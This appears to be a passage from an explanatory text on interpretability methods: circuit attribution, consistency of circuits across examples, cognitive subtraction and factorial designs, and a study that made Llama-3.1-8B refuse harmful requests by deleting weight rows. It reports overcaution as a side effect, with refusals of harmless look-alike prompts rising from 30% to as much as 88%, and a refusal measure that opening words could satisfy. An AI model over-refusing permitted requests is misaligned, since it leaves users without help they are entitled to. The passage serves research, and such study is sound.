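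JuntaLearner was tested on five tasks in each of three models. A circuit's score was the drop in the output measure from removing it, divided by the drop from patching every head. Scores were averaged over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits. JuntaLearner scored 0.65 with one setting per model, against 0.64 for patching each head separately, 0.56 for EAP and 0.51 for EAP-IG. So accounting for backups added very little on average to exact patching of single heads, and most of JuntaLearner's advantage over EAP and EAP-IG could come from avoiding their approximations. Pinning every eligible head lowered the scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and had mixed effects in the third model, Qwen3-1.7B.

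Attribution scores also predict the effects of large deletions fairly well, even if some individual scores are wrong. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B's weight matrices by their importance for general text and set the lowest-ranked 30% to zero. (A row is the group of weights that produces one output of a layer.) Perplexity rose from 10.6 to 98 when they ranked the rows with integrated gradients, and to 830 with LRP. Both increases are serious damage, but perplexity rose above 100,000 when they chose rows at random or used any of the rankings based on the size of weights or activations.

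### Averages that describe few of the examples

The second premise fails if the behaviour set mixes several mechanisms. Researchers can then split the set in two and test each circuit on both parts. But averages can mislead even when every example belongs to the same narrow task.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured how much the circuits for single examples have in common. They studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and another 200 to test them. Each example's circuit was the top 10% of components, and the task's circuit was every component that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They call this cut-off a consensus threshold, and also tried stricter ones, up to 100%.

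Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were consistent across examples. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, and components that appeared in the circuits of all 1,000 examples made up an average of 38.5% of each circuit. With single MLP neurons, the median was only 3.9% at the 50% threshold, and almost no neurons passed a threshold of 85%.

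The toxicity experiment on OPT selected neurons by their average scores, so the selected neurons may be only a small part of what produces any one toxic reply. But a small shared part can still be important. In most of the tasks Li and Subramani studied, removing the few shared neurons did far more damage than removing random ones.

The Mary and John task was an exception. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders and found 256 features that appeared in at least half of the circuits. Ablating all 256 left the model's accuracy at 100%. But when they ablated the top 10% of features for each sentence separately, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences.

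Part of this contrast comes from the number of features, since the top 10% for one sentence contains more than 1,000. Still, removing the shared features did not reduce accuracy, so the task clearly did not depend on them. For toxicity, a well-matched control set would similarly remove components that respond to a shared format, but it would not reveal the components that differ from one toxic reply to the next.

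### Subtraction when processes interact

Poorly matched controls are the most obvious threat to the third premise. Even with perfect matching, subtraction works only if the shared processes contribute equally to both sets.

Comparing two tasks in this way dates back at least to the nineteenth century, when Franciscus Donders measured how long people took to respond to a signal, with and without having to make a choice. He attributed the extra time to choosing (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, *Donders is dead*, 2015). Neuroscientists later applied the same reasoning to brain scans, subtracting the activity during one task from that during another. The reasoning relies on pure insertion, the assumption that adding one process leaves the others unchanged.

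Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argue that this assumption does not hold in the brain. They separately varied whether people recognised an object and whether they retrieved a name. The following invented figures show the kind of pattern they found in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that responds to objects.

| | No object | Object |
|---|---|---|
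| No name retrieved | 0 | 1 |
| Name retrieved | 0 | 2 |

Retrieving a name without an object has no effect on the region, but the region responds more strongly to objects when people name them. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one process depends on another. If we compare only the two conditions with an object, the difference is 2 − 1 = 1, and the region seems to retrieve names.

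A language model could behave in the same way. Suppose a component that helps to form any sentence contributes 1.0 to polite replies and 1.6 to toxic ones, because toxic replies are more emphatic. Subtraction leaves a score of 0.6, so the component looks partly specific to toxicity. Matching the examples more closely might not help, because the toxicity itself causes the difference.

Friston and colleagues recommend factorial designs, which test every combination of the processes. We can do this with the dangerous questions from earlier by varying harmful intent and alarming words separately:

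| Question | Harmful intent | Alarming word | Danger detector | Combination detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| "How can I get rid of my neighbour's dog for good?" | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| "What should I do if my dog has eaten rat poison?" | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| "How long should I bake a potato?" | no | no | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the first and third questions gives both detectors a score of 1. Comparing the second and fourth gives the danger detector 1 again but the combination detector 0, so only the danger detector responds to intent regardless of the wording. The review *Imaging neuroscience* (Friston, 1998) gives a similar example from reading. A brain region that responds more to words than to strings of unfamiliar symbols might look like a "word-form area", but it might respond to any string of letters, and more strongly when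 the reader is also retrieving a sound.

Subtraction can still be useful if the processes affect each other only slightly. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to another kind of brain imaging, recommends it as a starting point. Language model researchers also have an advantage over those who scan brains, because they can delete the selected components and see whether the behaviour changes.

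### Making a model refuse by deleting rows

Eswar and colleagues used this kind of deletion to test the fourth premise. Instead of removing a bad behaviour directly, they tried to make models refuse harmful requests by deleting the rows that led them to comply. They used 64 pairs of harmful and benign requests for each of five subjects: hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law. Their method has four steps:

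1. Measure how strongly the model favours a refusal at the end of the prompt. The output measure compares the logits of words that begin refusals, such as "Unfortunately", with those of words that begin compliant replies, such as "Sure".
2. Use LRP or integrated gradients to find how much each row pushes towards compliance on each prompt, and average this over the harmful and the benign requests separately.
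3. Replace the averages with percentile ranks within each layer, and combine them with the row's rank on general text.
4. Set the highest-scoring rows to zero.

The formula is

score = rank(harmful) − rank(benign) − λ × rank(general text).

With λ = 0.5, a row with ranks of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.20 scores 0.95 − 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.45. If the third rank, on general text, were 0.95 instead, the score would fall to 0.075. The last term protects rows that matter for ordinary text, much like the limit on control scores discussed earlier.

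For each combination of model, method and subject, Eswar and colleagues tried 36 settings of λ and the number of rows. They kept the settings with benign refusals of at most 10% and perplexity of at most 100, then chose the one with the most refusals of harmful requests. This makes the reported rates somewhat optimistic, although similar settings usually gave rates within 10 to 20 percentage points of the best.

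The edited Llama-3.1-8B models refused 82 to 95% of held-out requests about hate and crime. The original model had refused 49% of the requests about hate. The edited models refused at most 8% of the matched benign requests, and perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points. Selecting rows by average activation instead lowered refusals of requests about hate from 49% to 12%.

The side effects were much worse outside the matched requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Editing for hate or crime also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medicine and law, the LRP edits had to delete so many rows that the model could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems. The fourth premise therefore held in part, since the deletions produced the intended behaviour but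 also changed a lot of other behaviour.

The measure of refusal also has a weakness, because the method selects rows that affect the opening words of a refusal and the classifier that judged the replies is sensitive to the same kind of wording. A model that had learned only to begin its replies with "Unfortunately" might therefore score well. Eswar and colleagues point out that the edits also worked on 45 new categories of harmful request, with refusal rates of 76 to 98% for the hate and crime edits. But the same classifier judged those replies, so this is better evidence that the edits work on new subjects than that the refusals are genuine.

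### Random rows at the same depth

Any large deletion can change how a model behaves, and rows in some layers may matter more than rows in others. To test whether the choice of rows mattered, Eswar and colleagues deleted the same number of random rows from each layer. They did this for the LRP edits to Llama-3.1-8B, with three random selections for each subject.

| Subject | Share of rows deleted | Refusals, LRP rows | Refusals, random rows (average) |
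|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medicine | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Law | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The LRP rows did far better than the random ones in every case, so the choice of layers cannot explain the result. But this gap overstates the LRP edit's effect on the original model. For hate, random deletion lowered refusals from 49% to 27%, so the LRP edit was 54 points above the random one but only about 32 points above the original model.

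The results for medicine and law are harder to interpret because deleting 10% of a model's rows at random can leave it hardly able to write coherent text, including refusals. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, doing so raised perplexity from 10.6 to more than 20,000. The random selections also didn't use the term that protects rows important for general text. A fairer control would choose random rows from the same layers with similar ranks on general text, so that the main difference was the contrast between harmful and benign requests.

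### Why several different circuits can work

LRP and integrated gradients gave largely different lists of rows, although both produced refusals. Across all models and subjects, the Jaccard overlap between the top 1% of rows was 0.03 to 0.06, so the two lists shared about 6 to 11% of their rows, compared with about 1% for random lists.

Both lists can work because a model often has more than one way to reach the same result. Suppose ten rows each add 1 to the score for complying with a harmful request, and the score for refusing is 6.5. The model complies, since 10 is more than 6.5. If we delete rows 1 to 4, the score for complying falls to 6 and the model refuses. Deleting rows 5 to 8 instead also makes it refuse, although the two groups have no row in common. Deleting either group is enough to change the behaviour, but neither group is the unique cause of compliance, and no single row is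 necessary for it.

If we deleted the toxic neurons that LRP selected in OPT and toxicity fell, we would know that removing this group was enough to reduce toxicity. We would not know whether removing another group would have worked equally well, or whether this group contains the whole mechanism. Eswar and colleagues make the same distinction and do not claim that their rows are necessary or unique.

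Researchers use "sufficient" and "necessary" in different ways, which can make similar experiments sound contradictory. Eswar and colleagues call a set of rows sufficient if deleting it is enough to make the model refuse. Li and Subramani call a circuit necessary if deleting it lowers accuracy more than deleting random components does. Both groups deleted components and compared the result with a random control. Neither tested whether the components could produce the behaviour alone, which is what faithfulness measures.

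It is also hard to predict which method will find the most useful group. In the two smallest Llama models, integrated gradients produced more refusals than LRP for nine of the ten combinations of model and subject. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each method produced more refusals than the other about half the time. A researcher who finds that LRP works best on one model would still have to compare the methods on another model.

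### Circuits for other tasks

A circuit can beat random components simply because it contains parts that the model uses for almost everything. Li and Subramani tested for this by deleting one task's circuit and measuring the damage to other tasks. For each task, they calculated

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from deleting its own circuit − average drop from deleting the other tasks' circuits.

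If deleting the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and deleting one of the other five circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points. The next table shows the average gap and the paper's measure of necessity. Necessity is the accuracy after deleting random components minus the accuracy after deleting the circuit, as a share of the original accuracy.

| Components | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap |
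|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Deleting a task's EAP-IG circuit, made of heads and blocks, did a great deal of damage, but deleting another task's circuit did almost as much. The circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, more than double the 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

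For these larger components, Li and Subramani drew random controls from outside the circuit and tried to match its number of heads and blocks. But in Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuits contain about 19 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves too few for a matched control. The necessity of 0.56 may therefore be partly due to deleting more blocks from the circuit than from the control. Controls for single neurons do not have this problem, because a circuit contains only a small share of the model's neurons.

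Comparing the circuits did not usually isolate a task either. Li and Subramani took the set difference between circuits for pairs of tasks, but deleting the selected heads and blocks generally harmed other tasks at least as much as the intended one. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. Smaller components seem easier to separate by task, which fits Christ and colleagues' better results with single weights. However, the neuron results show that smaller components also vary more between examples.

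Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar problem with attention heads. In Qwen3-1.7B, deleting the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest was among the most effective ways to disrupt four of the five tasks. But on their measure that favours small circuits, deleting the heads chosen for three of the tasks damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one. The same heads often ranked near the top for several tasks.

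### Controls for a causal claim

A convincing version of the toxicity experiment on OPT would compare the selected neurons with other groups of 100. The results might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Neurons deleted | Toxic replies on held-out prompts | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% |
| Selected for toxicity | 3% | 59% |
| Random, from the same layers and with similar control scores | 9% | 59% |
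| Selected for repetition | 4% | 59% |

Comparing against randomly chosen neurons shows that deleting any 100 neurons would not be enough. One random group is too few, because a group with no special connection to toxicity would have a larger effect than it half the time. Such a group would have a larger effect than all of three random groups one time in four, and than all of 19 one time in 20.

Deleting the neurons selected for repetition reduces toxicity almost as much as deleting those selected for toxicity, so both groups may affect something more general, such as how readily the model continues an angry sentence. Accuracy on other tasks would not reveal this more general effect if none of those tasks depended on what the neurons affect. If deleting the repetition neurons had left 9% of replies toxic, the researcher would have a much better case that the neurons selected for toxicity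 were specific to it.

The held-out prompts need to include harmless ones that resemble the toxic set, since the refusal edits looked much more precise on matched requests than on OR-Bench-Hard. People also need to read some of the replies in full, because a lower score from an automatic rater could mean that the model has become polite, or only that it now avoids the words that raise the score.
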